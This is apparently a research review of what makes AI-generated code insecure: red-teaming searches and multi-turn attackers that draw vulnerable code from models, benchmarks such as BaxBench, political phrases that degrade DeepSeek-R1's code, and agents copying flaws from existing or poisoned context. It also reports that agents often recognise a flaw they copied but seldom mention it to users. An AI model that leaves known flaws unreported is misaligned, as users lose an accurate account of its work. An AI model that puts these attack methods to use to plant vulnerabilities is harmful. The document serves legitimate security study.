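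ASTRA estimates the risk of every class, but those estimates wouldn't be enough to show which classes make generated code less secure. The search deliberately returns to requests that have worked, so a harmless coding context could get a high estimate because ASTRA often paired it with a difficult bug type.

An appendix comes closer to separating the factors. Xu and colleagues removed one dimension at a time from the search and measured the attack success rate on four small models:

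| Model | All dimensions | Without bug type | Without language features | Without coding context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 99% | 92% | 95% | 75% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99% | 98% | 98% | 84% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 100% | 98% | 99% | 91% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 99% | 96% | 98% | 83% |

Removing coding context had the largest effect on every model. The researchers suspect that models associate particular flaws with particular settings. For example, a model might write code that prevents command injection in a web server but not in a command-line program.

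The judge could also explain the difference, because static analysers report flaws more readily in code that handles a web request. Without the coding-context dimension, the search may have produced fewer programs of that kind, and so fewer reports, even if the models were just as likely to write insecure code. The figures show that coding context helps ASTRA find code that its judge flags as vulnerable, but not that context changes what models write. The appendix also doesn't test the search without task type, although the paper does break down results for three defended models by task type and code complexity.

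### Conversations and security rules

Other teams from the contest divided up requests differently. In *REDCODER*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the course of a conversation. Their automated attacker, RedCoder, takes one of 170 tasks, which together cover 43 CWEs, and adapts each message to the model's previous answer for up to five turns. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote vulnerable code in 9% to 24% of cases when they received the tasks directly, and in 39% to 65% of cases in conversations with RedCoder.

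Part of that increase may come from the amount of code. A conversation counted as vulnerable if CodeGuru found a flaw in any answer, so a five-turn conversation offered up to five chances. Many of the tasks were also unusual, since some named the flaw to produce and others described the unsafe behaviour. But the build-up of risk over several turns does seem to matter. A filter that checked each exchange separately hardly changed the results. One that checked the whole conversation reduced the rate from 61% to 25% for CodeGemma, though only from 65% to 55% for Qwen2.5-Coder.

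Mo and colleagues also tried four general methods for making chatbots give harmful answers. In 14 of 16 comparisons, these methods produced less vulnerable code than giving the model the task directly. They are designed to make a model agree to a request, but a model can agree and still write secure code.

The contest's winning defenders, from the University of Illinois, built their requests from code with known flaws. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) gathered about 92,000 pieces of code from a vulnerability database, existing datasets, and a language model asked to break specific security rules. CodeGuru confirmed flaws in 7,288 of them, covering 90 CWEs, which CodeQL helped classify. The same language model then turned these examples into about 69,000 requests, which the team used mainly for training. About 26,000 are for writing new code, 21,000 for continuing harmless code,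 and 21,000 for changing code that is already vulnerable.

| | Coding context | Bug type | Task type | Also varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot study | Surrounding code, for one flaw | 24 CWEs | Completion only | Wording, language |
| ASTRA | Yes | Four broad classes | Writing, completing, refactoring | Language features |
| RedCoder | Not a planned factor | 43 CWEs | Mainly writing | Course of the conversation |
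| PurpCode | Not a planned factor | 90 CWEs | Writing, completing, editing | How explicitly the request calls for the flaw |

PurpCode's three groups draw on the same collection of flaws, which should help in comparing task types. However, Liu and colleagues note that some of the editing requests only ask the model to repeat vulnerable code or repair part of it. CodeGuru would then report flaws that the model didn't introduce, and this alone would make editing look more dangerous than writing.

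Amazon narrowed its next contest to secure web applications. Teams work with assistants that modify and extend existing applications over several turns. This allows more realistic projects, but the contest can't show whether models behave differently on other kinds of software.

How a red team selects its requests can matter as much as how it divides them up. Liu and colleagues tested several models on 1,000 conversations that rival teams had used against an early version of PurpCode. They also wrote XSCode, a set of 589 short, harmless coding requests that mention security-related terms but express no preference about security. CodeGuru checked the code in both tests. Claude Sonnet 4, which the red-team conversations were not designed to attack, gave secure answers in 57% of them and in 85% of the XSCode requests, even though XSCode counts a refusal as a failure. An attack success rate of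 50% or 70% therefore applies to the requests a red team's search has kept, and is a poor guide to how often a typical user would receive vulnerable code.

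## Coding context: who is assumed to supply the input

A command-line tool can often omit checks that a web application needs, because a user who types a strange file name mostly puts their own files at risk. Xu and colleagues were unsure whether models had learned this difference. A model that had would infer from the request who supplies the input and write its code accordingly.

Programmers often don't say who will supply the input. One who asks for a function that returns a picture, given its name, may be writing a private script or a public website. The model can only guess from clues such as a web framework among the imports, a variable called `request`, or a mention of customers, and it can guess wrong in either direction. A website is vulnerable if the code doesn't check that the path stays inside one folder. If the model adds that check to a personal file viewer, the owner can no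 longer open files elsewhere, which may defeat the purpose of the tool.

Local programs can also receive untrusted input. A program that unpacks archives runs on its user's computer, but whoever made the archive chose the file names inside it. A model that had learned to be careful only with web code would miss cases like this, so a good test has to vary the source of the input as well as the kind of program.

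### How to test the hypothesis

A direct test would ask the model for the same function twice, once for a script that handles the programmer's own pictures and once for a web server that passes it a file name chosen by a visitor. The function's name, arguments, result and programming language would stay the same. The tester could then call each generated function with the same dangerous file name and record whether it returned a file from outside the picture folder.

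Recording this behaviour applies the same standard in both settings, whereas counting vulnerabilities would not, because the same function is vulnerable in one and acceptable in the other. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) studied how existing code affects new code. It gave agents identical tasks and changed only the neighbouring code, without affecting whether a given answer was secure, so the same exploit tests could be used throughout. Moving a function from a script to a website does affect whether it is secure, so the tester has to measure what the code does before deciding in which setting that is a vulnerability.

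Two more groups of requests would make the result easier to interpret. Requests with no stated setting would show how the model writes code by default. If that code resembled its code for private scripts, the model would seem to write for a well-meaning user unless the request suggested otherwise. Requests with an added but irrelevant detail would show how much any change in wording alters the code.

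Labels such as "prototype", "internal tool" and "production service" would need separate tests, because they are only weak evidence of who supplies the input. Employees may use an internal tool to open files from customers, and a company may put a prototype online unchanged.

Xu and colleagues did not report a comparison of this kind, and removing coding context from ASTRA's search was only an indirect test. The other evidence is also indirect, coming from benchmarks that contain only web applications, from reminders to write secure code, and from changes to details irrelevant to the task.

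### Web servers in BaxBench

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests models on back ends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 frameworks in six programming languages. In each task, the model writes a complete back end from a description and a list of endpoints, the addresses at which the server accepts requests.

One scenario is a calculator that should accept a sum such as `3 + 4 - 2` at the endpoint `/compute` and return 5. In Python, the shortest solution passes the text to `eval`, a built-in function that runs whatever expression it receives. This is mostly harmless on the programmer's own computer, where the programmer could run the same code anyway, but on a web server it lets any visitor run code. The benchmark therefore sends each calculator code instead of a sum, as well as a power so large that computing it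 could tie up the server.

BaxBench's tests interact with a running server mainly through its endpoints, so the same tests work for every language and framework. They can also check the server's files, database, and use of memory and processing time. This lets BaxBench apply one standard to all 392 tasks, but all of them concern the web. Attacks succeed against about half of the working programs, and the benchmark does not include a comparable result for a calculator that someone runs at home.

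Newer models have improved on these tasks. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write new scenarios with functional and exploit tests. To confirm that an exploit test detects the intended flaw, it takes a working program and adds or removes the flaw, which gives it a vulnerable version and a secure one. It does this using a description of the flaw, without seeing the attack. It keeps the test only if the attack succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the secure one.

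The result, AutoBaxBench, has 40 new scenarios in three levels of difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had the highest scores in the study:

| Scenarios | Average number of endpoints | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 1.9 | 81% | 60% |
| AutoBaxBench, easy | 1 | 81% | 36% |
| AutoBaxBench, medium | 3 | 84% | 40% |
| AutoBaxBench, hard | 5 | 83% | 25% |

Across all 40 new scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 wrote working and secure programs 36% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed at around 28%.

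Much of the drop from 60% to 36% comes from stricter tests. Sonnet 4.5's score on the original BaxBench scenarios fell from 60% to 44% when von Arx and colleagues used their software to write new tests for them. The new tests often tried more forms of an attack or looked for additional flaws. The researchers checked all 71 new exploit tests for these scenarios by hand and found only one unsound, so most of the extra failures are probably real.

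In both sets of tests, some attacks overloaded the server with very large or numerous inputs, although the task had set no limit on how much data the server should handle. Von Arx and colleagues judged that these tests were often spurious and left them out of their main results. Even a task that makes clear that strangers will supply the input may leave open what they are likely to send.

The researchers suggest extending their method to command-line programs. That would give local tasks exploit tests of a similar standard, but a fair comparison would still need functions that do the same work in both settings.

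### A login system for an online shop

A request can also describe the setting in detail. Dora, Lunkad and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of LLM-Generated Web Application Code*, asked five models for a login system for an online shop. Their four prompts named the kind of site and asked for secure code that followed industry standards. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3.

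The researchers compared the code with a security checklist. Only Gemini's code locked an account after repeated failed logins, and only Grok's code limited login attempts from one network address. Only Claude's code protected against cross-site request forgery, in which another website sends unwanted requests through the browser of someone who has logged in. None of the five models' code offered a second login step, such as a code from a phone.

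A misunderstanding about the users is unlikely to explain these gaps, because an online shop is obviously open to strangers and the prompts included explicit requests for security. The models may have identified the setting correctly but omitted some of the precautions it requires.

However, a missing checklist item isn't always a vulnerability. The list includes password expiry and rules about which characters a password must contain, but Dora and colleagues note that the US standards agency NIST advises against both. The audit also has no equivalent for code that runs locally, since a private script rarely needs a login page.

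A small test from April 2026 suggests that security varies considerably among generated web applications. Amplifying, which benchmarks the decisions that coding agents make, had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex build web applications in 12 sessions and ran 33 exploit tests. The agents met 84.7% and 83.3% of the main security requirements. The framework mattered more than the agent. FastAPI applications scored 92% to 96%, while Next.js applications scored 73% to 75%. This may be because some frameworks provide defences that others leave to the programmer. The size of the difference is uncertain with so few sessions, but a single "web" category could hide a lot of variation.

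### Why a higher rate on the web is ambiguous

Suppose a benchmark found vulnerabilities in 50% of web applications and 20% of command-line tools. Even if the model and the judge's standard were the same for both, the rates could differ because there are more possible mistakes to make in a web application.

If a model makes a mistake at 20% of opportunities, and the mistakes are independent, a program with one opportunity is vulnerable 20% of the time. A program with three is vulnerable 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), and a program with five 67% of the time. A web application that handles logins, a database and uploaded files offers many opportunities, including for flaws such as cross-site scripting that rarely arise in programs that don't produce web pages. Web applications could therefore be vulnerable far more often than other programs, even if the model makes mistakes at the same rate per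 opportunity in both.

The number of possible flaws only partly explains the results. In AutoBaxBench, the exploit tests cover an average of 1.6 types of flaw per scenario at the easy level, 2.7 at the medium level and 3.5 at the hard level. Sonnet 4.5 did worst on the hard scenarios, as expected from the calculation, but slightly better on the medium ones than on the easy ones. Some flaws are harder to avoid than others, and the levels differ in more than the number of endpoints per scenario.

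Comparing one flaw in functions of the same size would remove most of this ambiguity. Without this comparison, BaxBench can show that models write insecure web applications, but not whether they would have written the same code for a private user.

### Reminders that someone may attack

A security reminder implies that there could be an attacker, even if it doesn't mention one, so the model has less context to infer. BaxBench has three versions of its requests: one with no reminder, one with a general reminder, and one that names the relevant security flaws. A user could easily add the general reminder but might not know enough to write the specific one.

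Von Arx and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 on BaxBench both without a reminder and, in a separate experiment, with an instruction to follow security best practice and avoid common vulnerabilities. The table gives the share of programs that were working and secure, with the share that worked in brackets:

| Exploit tests | No reminder | General reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Original BaxBench tests | 60% (81%) | 70% (80%) |
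| Stricter new tests | 44% (81%) | 54% (78%) |

The reminder added 10 percentage points under both sets of tests, while the share of programs that worked fell by one to three points. Among the programs that worked, the insecure share fell from about 26% to 13% under the original tests and from 46% to 31% under the stricter ones. The model wrote only one program per task, but with 392 tasks, chance alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 10 points.

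This gain is relevant to the hypothesis because every task already described a web server, so a model that fully accounted for hostile visitors should have gained little from a reminder. Sonnet 4.5 evidently could write more secure servers than it did by default. The reminder may have changed the model's assumption about the visitors, or may just have directed more of its effort to security.

In Kabanov's study, having the model first write down who might attack the program, and how, helped more than a general instruction. This may be because models often fail to consider the attacker. But writing the analysis also gave the models an extra step in which to plan their defences, so the gain may not come from the change in context alone.

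Coding agents respond to security instructions less predictably. Von Arx and colleagues told two agents to write their own correctness and security tests, then compared them with the same models answering once with a general reminder. On the original BaxBench tests, GPT-5 improved from 52% to 59% inside Codex, mostly because more of its programs worked. Sonnet 4.5 fell from 70% to 54% inside Claude Code. Since the instruction and the tools changed together, the experiment can't show which caused the drop. Sun and colleagues found that general security hints reduced but didn't stop the copying of insecure code from a repository.

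### Whether it helps to name the flaw

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that instructions about specific CWEs consistently work better than general ones. According to the review, Bruni and colleagues reduced vulnerability rates by up to 56% by opening the prompt with a security-conscious role for the model. Aldosari and Aldawsari reported an improvement of up to 77% with instructions about particular CWEs. Kharma and colleagues reported a 94.5% reduction with a prompt that combined advice on the relevant CWE, universal security rules and safeguards for the programming language.

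These figures don't show how much naming the flaw contributes. Bruni and colleagues tested three GPT models, while Aldosari and Aldawsari tested three open-source models, and both figures are maximums. The prompt from Kharma and colleagues included both general and specific advice. Bruni and colleagues got an even larger reduction, 68.7%, by having the model repeatedly criticise and improve its code. A fair comparison would give the same model the same tasks with each kind of reminder, and count how many of the programs worked.

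Specific security advice can substantially reduce how often a model's code works. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) tested four open-weight models on CWEval, the benchmark of short functions with exploit tests, and gave them entries from the CWE catalogue that seemed relevant to each task. On average, the entries made the code more secure but less likely to work.

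One of the tasks is a JavaScript function that stores user-supplied values in an HTTP header, a line of information sent with a web request or response. An attacker can add their own header lines by putting a line break in a value. When Qwen3-Coder-30B received only the task, it omitted the check for line breaks in all five attempts, even though the task stated that the values came from users.

With the CWE entries, the model checked for line breaks. But in four of five attempts, it also allowed only one language in the header that lists a reader's preferred languages. The resulting function blocked the attack but also rejected normal values such as `en-US,en;q=0.9`, which means American English first and any other English second.

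Specific advice also requires someone to know which flaw to name. A request describes what the program should do, and the header task, for example, doesn't mention line breaks. When Al Mamun and Uddin searched the catalogue with the text of each task, the five closest entries included the correct CWE only 47.1% of the time. They raised this to 89.1% by rewriting the catalogue in terms closer to code, having a model draft a possible insecure solution to use in the search, and then ranking the results by relevance.

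The full system, SecGent, uses the selected entries to write functional and security tests before it writes the program. If a test fails, it tries to fix the code, and keeps a change only if results improve on one kind of test and don't get worse on the other. In the header example, SecGent's code rejected line breaks but otherwise left the values alone, and four of its five attempts passed both of CWEval's tests. Across the four open-weight models, SecGent's average correct-and-secure rate was 15.5% higher than with the CWE entries alone. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate was 92.1%.

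SecGent's results suggest that naming the flaw works best when something also checks that the program still works. They don't isolate the effect of the wording, because SecGent also adds tests and repairs. A score of 92.1% on short functions is also weak evidence of performance on larger tasks. Kadam notes that most of the working solutions agents produced for SusVibes, the benchmark of feature requests for existing projects, were insecure even when the request included hints about the vulnerability.

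### Details that should not matter

Changing the context can also affect code for reasons unrelated to who supplies the input. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike describes an experiment on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike kept the coding tasks the same and changed only a phrase about who or what the code was for.

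The experiment had 50 tasks in ten categories, including databases, web development and cryptography. The system prompt described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. CrowdStrike added phrases such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Taiwan", alone or together, to make 121 versions, including one with no addition. Each model gave 30,250 answers, five for every task in each version.

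DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases without an added phrase, and in 27.2% when the instructions placed the work in an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the rise is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate.

That one comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Each version produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 were vulnerable. With 120 versions compared with the original, chance could produce one or two increases of that size. The example also added two details at once, so the increase could come from the control system, from Tibet or from the combination. Stronger evidence comes from CrowdStrike's finding that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement, all politically sensitive in China, led to significantly less secure code.

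The judge was another language model, which scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). CrowdStrike compared it with a human reviewer on 85 answers and found it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. But generated code can include the name of the organisation it is for, so the names that affected DeepSeek-R1 might also have affected the judge. Checking the judge's accuracy separately for each version would help rule this out.

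In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community, using a prompt that contained several sensitive terms. One resulting application stored passwords properly but never checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Requests for a football fan club's website also produced flaws, though CrowdStrike describes them as much less severe.

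CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the effect. It thinks the model is unlikely to have been deliberately trained to write insecure code, and suggests that training it to follow Chinese political rules may have given it negative associations with certain groups. Whatever the cause, a difference between requests for a script and requests for a website might partly reflect associations with the words themselves. A test of the hypothesis therefore needs several wordings for each setting, and irrelevant changes for comparison.

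Some of CrowdStrike's other phrases, including "for a critical infrastructure system" and "in a highly sensitive environment", do suggest a greater risk of attack. A model that adjusted its code to the risk might write more carefully when given them. CrowdStrike tested these phrases but published no separate vulnerability rates for them.

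## Coding context: the security of the code already there

Coding context also includes the code already in a project. Before changing a project, a coding agent usually reads some of its files to find functions to reuse and conventions to follow. If those files are insecure, the agent may repeat their flaws in the code it writes.

The effect of existing code is easier to test than that of a program's setting, because changing the existing code doesn't affect whether a given answer is secure. Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich could therefore use the same tasks and exploit tests throughout. They tested agents built on models from 2026 in two settings.

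### New web applications beside old ones

In the first setting, an agent adds a web application to a folder that already holds several finished ones. Sun and colleagues took 24 scenarios from AutoBaxBench, the newer set of web-server tasks, and asked for each in four frameworks, which made 96 tasks. One scenario is a service that stores text templates and can import a template from a file on the server. A carelessly written import function would let users read files they should not see.

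The existing applications, or neighbours, do different jobs, and the new application doesn't need them. Each neighbour has a secure and an insecure version. The researchers made these by preparing a small patch for each flaw, which they could apply to fix the flaw or remove to bring it back. They ran the functional and exploit tests on every version to check that it worked and had the intended level of security. An agent received either no neighbours or up to five that shared at least one possible type of flaw with its task.

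Insecure neighbours lowered the correct-and-secure rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points, compared with no neighbours. The agents were not told to look at the neighbours or to write secure code.

The drop with insecure neighbours ranged from 2.1 points for Claude Opus 5 to 4.5 points for GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model. Each agent made 288 attempts per condition, so these drops amount to only about 6 to 13 successes, and any one of them could be due to chance. The difference between insecure and secure neighbours is stronger evidence, averaging 7.8 points and reaching 12.5 points, or about 36 attempts, for GPT-5.6 Sol. All three agents did worst with insecure neighbours and best with secure ones. In a further test that required the agents to follow the existing style, both effects grew when the number of neighbours rose from one to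 five.

### Missing code in real C and C++ projects

The second setting uses five real projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the document software Ghostscript. Each task starts from a known memory-safety flaw, which lets the program read or write outside the memory it should use. Sun and colleagues removed the code around the flaw and had the agent fill the gap from a short description that did not mention the flaw. Each task has two versions, which differ in whether similar code elsewhere in the project contains the necessary safety check.

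One task comes from OpenSC, which works with smart cards. The agent has to build the path of a file on the card by adding two bytes to the path of its parent folder. The array that holds the path has a fixed size, so the code should first check that there is room. In simplified form:

```c
if (path->len >= MAX_PATH - 2)
    return ERROR;
path->value[path->len++] = id / 256;
path->value[path->len++] = id % 256;
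```

The project already has code that does this job for another type of card. That code includes the first two lines in the secure version of the project and omits them in the insecure version. In one example from each version, GPT-5.6 Sol found the code, remarked that it matched the task, and reused it. The attack crashed the program in the insecure version but failed in the secure one, where the existing code had the check.

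Editing the similar code might have removed the flaw under test or added another way to trigger it. To rule this out, the researchers built both versions of each project twice, once with the original vulnerable code in the gap and once with the official fix. They ran the known attack on all four builds. The attack crashed both builds with the vulnerable code and neither build with the fix, so the edits had not changed the flaw.

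All five agents did much worse when the similar code was insecure. The gap in the correct-and-secure rate ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, with 91% beside secure code and 42% beside insecure code. Each agent made 100 attempts in each condition, so chance can't explain a difference of that size.

The gap may not be typical, though. Each agent's 100 attempts came from only 20 tasks, all chosen because the project contained closely similar code, and many programming tasks may have no such code to copy. The researchers started with 804 flaws whose fixes changed a single function. Their software found sufficiently similar code for 253 of them, and the researchers reviewed about 50 of those by hand to select the 20.

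The comparison also has no baseline without surrounding code, because an agent can't complete these functions without it. It therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from insecure surrounding code making the generated code less secure, and how much from secure code making it more secure. An attempt also counted as correct if the project built and the attack failed, even if the generated code did the wrong thing.

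The agents may also have remembered these public projects from training. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source code in half of its attempts but failed because it had no network access. GLM 5.3's reasoning referred to recalling the original in 64% of attempts. This could have raised or lowered the overall rates, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between the two versions of each task, because the missing code was the same in both.

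### Telling the agent how to treat existing code

Programmers often ask an agent to match a project's style. Sun and colleagues tested this instruction, a warning not to bring in bugs from existing code, and a general reminder to follow good security practice. In the C and C++ projects, the gap between secure and insecure existing code changed as follows:

| Added instruction | Gap across the five agents |
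|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| Warning about existing code, or general security reminder | 11 to 32 points |

In the web tasks, telling the model to follow the existing style also strengthened the effects of both secure and insecure surrounding code. For GLM 5.3, the drop in security with insecure surrounding code doubled from 4.5 to 9 points. A harmless request for consistency can therefore make an agent's code more or less secure, depending on how secure the project's existing code is.

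In the web tasks with insecure neighbours, the warning brought Claude Opus 5 back to its rate with no neighbours, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat, and made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. With the warning, the agents also gained less from secure neighbours than when they had to follow the style. The researchers conclude that the warning makes agents rely less on existing code in general, but doesn't help them separate its good parts from its bad ones.

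The general reminder improved security even when agents had no neighbouring code, as it had in earlier tests on web servers, but existing code still influenced the results. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all 100 attempts beside secure C and C++ code but in only 68 of 100 beside insecure code. The model could evidently write the safety checks, but it often left them out when similar code nearby lacked them.

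In the C and C++ projects, the general reminder narrowed the gap more for GLM 5.3 and the two Claude models, while the warning about existing code worked better for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

### Agents mostly copy flaws that fit the task

Insecure neighbouring code could affect new code in two ways. An agent might copy a particular unsafe pattern, or signs of careless work might make it less careful about everything. To distinguish between these, Sun and colleagues gave agents neighbouring code with types of flaw that could not arise in the new application. The agents had to follow the existing style, which should have made any influence easier to see.

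These neighbours had only small effects, and the direction varied between agents. The researchers also gave neighbours just one type of flaw at a time. Agents then wrote more flaws of that type, while the frequency of other types changed little. The increases were largest for poorly protected passwords and other credentials, path traversal, and cross-site scripting.

The results suggest that models copy flaws from existing code rather than becoming careless in general, so the effects of existing code and bug type can't be studied entirely separately. A project with unsafe file handling may make an agent's file handling less secure without affecting its database queries, and a single vulnerability rate for all flaws would partly hide this difference.

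### Recognising a flaw without reporting it

An agent might copy a flaw because it doesn't know the code is unsafe. Sun and colleagues tested this with three agents, using vulnerable code that each had written alongside existing insecure C and C++ code. They asked each agent whether its code contained any bugs and, in a separate copy of the conversation, why it had written the code that way. The researchers classified the answers by hand and counted a flaw as recognised only if the agent identified the specific bug, since a general warning could apply to almost any program.

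| Agent | Said it had followed similar insecure code | Identified the flaw when asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.8% | 75.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 75.8% | 69.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.0% | 64.2% |

On average, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases and said they had followed existing code in 76.5%. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of how it made its choice, but here the explanations agree with the experiment, in which changing the existing code changed the result.

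The agents rarely mentioned the flaw unless someone asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about it in 11.8% of the final messages that accompanied vulnerable code, and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%. GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never did.

Asking for a review afterwards looks like an easy precaution, and the researchers recommend building one into coding agents. But they asked only agents that had written vulnerable code, so the results don't show how often agents would raise false alarms about secure code.

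Sun and colleagues also worry that a copied flaw could become an example for the next agent, spreading insecure code through a project. The increase from one neighbour to five makes this plausible. But they tested only one change at a time, so they didn't measure what happens over a series of changes or when people fix flaws along the way.

### An experiment that found no clear effect

An earlier experiment in *SoK*, a survey of AI for code by researchers at the University of Illinois, reached the opposite conclusion. It tested whether models learn vulnerabilities from an example in the prompt. The researchers took 200 vulnerable C and C++ functions, covering 75 types of flaw, from BigVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities. They showed six models either the vulnerable function or its repaired version, then asked for a new function in the same programming style. A language model judged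 whether the new function contained the same type of flaw as the vulnerable original.

| Model | After the repaired function | After the vulnerable function | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 46.5% | 1.0 |
| o3 | 40.5% | 45.0% | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 53.0% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.5% | 49.0% | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 | 45.5% | 48.0% | 2.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47.5% | 50.5% | 3.0 |

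None of the differences was statistically significant, but the data are too limited to support the researchers' conclusion that current models resist learning vulnerabilities from a single example. With 200 functions in each group, only a rise of roughly 10 points in a model's rate would have been significant. An effect of 7.8 points, the average difference between secure and insecure neighbours in the web tasks, could easily have gone undetected.

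All six differences are also in the same direction. This is suggestive, but the models were given the same 200 examples, so their results aren't six independent confirmations. The paper's figures also aren't fully consistent. It reports an average of 47.8 flaws per model that appeared only after the vulnerable example and 31.2 that appeared only after the repaired one, which would be a net difference of about 8 points, but its table shows 3.3.

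### What could explain the conflict

The two studies differ in several ways at once, but a third, *Comment Traps* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), helps narrow down the explanations. It tested code that had been disabled by turning it into a comment, as programmers often do while experimenting. The researchers removed a defective piece of code from each of 1,000 Python files, put it back nearby as a comment, and had GitHub Copilot and Cursor fill the gap. They then used CodeQL to check whether the defect had returned.

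| Experiment | Existing code | How the model worked | Judge | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SoK* | One function, from a different domain | Single answer | Language model | 3.3 |
| Huang and colleagues | Disabled code that once filled the gap | Single completion | CodeQL | 9 to 13 |
| Sun and colleagues, web | Up to five unneeded applications | Agent | Exploit tests | 7.8 |
| Sun and colleagues, C and C++ | Closely similar code in the project | Agent | Exploit test | 35.4 |

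The differences aren't fully comparable. Huang and colleagues compared defective comments with no added comment, while the other three rows show the difference between insecure and secure code. Also, only 207 of their 1,000 defects were vulnerabilities, and the tools reproduced these less often than some other types of defect.

Insecure code in the context can make a model's output less secure even when the model isn't working as an agent. Huang and colleagues found this effect in single completions, as Pearce and colleagues had with an insecure function next to the code Copilot was completing. Agents might be more susceptible because they can search a project and choose what to copy, but none of these studies gave a model the same task both as an agent and as a single completion.

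The use of older models in *SoK* is also an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4o showed almost no difference there but produced more defects when Copilot and Cursor used it beside defective comments.

The judge probably matters more. In a separate test on BigVul, the six models in *SoK* were poor at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones, with F1 scores of 0.61 to 0.66. F1 combines the share of flaws a judge finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect judge scores 1. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a judge of about this quality flags 70% of vulnerable functions and 40% of safe ones. If an insecure example raised the true vulnerability rate from 20% to 30%, the judge would report a rise from 46% to 49%, which would look much like the result in the paper.

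Even so, a poor judge may not be the whole explanation. The same hypothetical judge would reduce a true gap of 35 points to about 11, twice the largest difference measured for any of the six models. The effect in that experiment was therefore probably smaller than in the C and C++ projects.

The results may differ because the existing code was not equally relevant to each task. The main prompt in *SoK* asked for a function that solved a different problem in a different domain and did not copy the example's logic, so a missing length check in the example may have no equivalent in the new function. In the C and C++ projects, the existing code did almost the same job as the missing code. Neighbouring code with flaws that didn't fit the task also had little effect on agents.

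Other evidence suggests that relevance matters. Huang and colleagues found fewer defects when they replaced the defective comment with random, defect-free code of the same length, so the mere presence of a comment doesn't explain the increase. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that insecure examples from a code library made models' answers less secure, and that the similarity between the example and the request was one factor in this effect.

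However, *SoK* reports much the same results with other prompts, including one for a related function and one that told the model to follow the example's patterns exactly. This is evidence against relevance as the full explanation, although an unreliable judge could have hidden a difference in these tests too.

The amount of surrounding code may matter as well. An agent working on a C project has to read other files to learn things such as how the project represents a path, whereas a model asked for a standalone function can ignore most of what the example does. Sun and colleagues suggest that this dependence on other files explains why the gap was so much larger in the C and C++ projects than in the web tasks. But the scoring also differed. The C and C++ tasks tested for a single flaw, while a web application had to avoid every flaw in its tests, so an application that already failed for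 another reason couldn't score lower by copying a flaw from the surrounding code.

A direct test could separate the effect of the context code's relevance from the effects of the agent and the judge. It would use the C and C++ tasks with a model that answers once, put either the similar function or an unrelated one in the prompt, in a secure or an insecure version, and run the existing exploit tests on the answers. For now, the best interpretation is that insecure code has a large effect when it closely matches the task, and a small or uncertain one otherwise.

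### Suggestions based on recent edits

Code that is no longer in the project may still influence a model. Some editors now predict the programmer's next change, which may be several lines away or in another file, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. To make these next-edit suggestions, the editor gives a model the programmer's recent edits, recently viewed code, and related code from other files.

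Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Tab, Tab, Bug*, tested whether insecure material from these sources reappears in the suggestions. They built Java test cases from patterns in popular GitHub projects and ran them on Zeta, the model behind the editor Zed. They then reproduced a selection by hand in Zed, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Trae. The table gives the share of suggestions that contained the flaw in question:

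| Where the insecure material was | Zeta | Average of the four editors |
|---|---|---|
| Recent edits that built database queries unsafely | 33% | 55% |
| A password that the programmer typed and then removed | 100% | 90% |
| A secret, such as an access key, in a recently viewed file | 70% | 77.5% |
| Test code that handled file paths unsafely | 100% | 100% |

For the unsafe queries, the code around the cursor already used a safe method, but some suggestions followed the programmer's earlier edits instead. The results ranged from 80% in Cursor to none in Zed, though the exact figures are uncertain because there were only ten cases per editor.

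These percentages also don't isolate the effect of insecure context, because the researchers didn't run the same cases with secure versions of the context. Zeta often wrote insecure code without any bad example. When the surrounding code gave no hint about which encryption or hashing method to use, Zeta suggested a weak one in 90% of cases. So some of the unsafe path handling might have appeared anyway. The password and the secret are clearer evidence of the context's effect, since the model repeated specific values from it.

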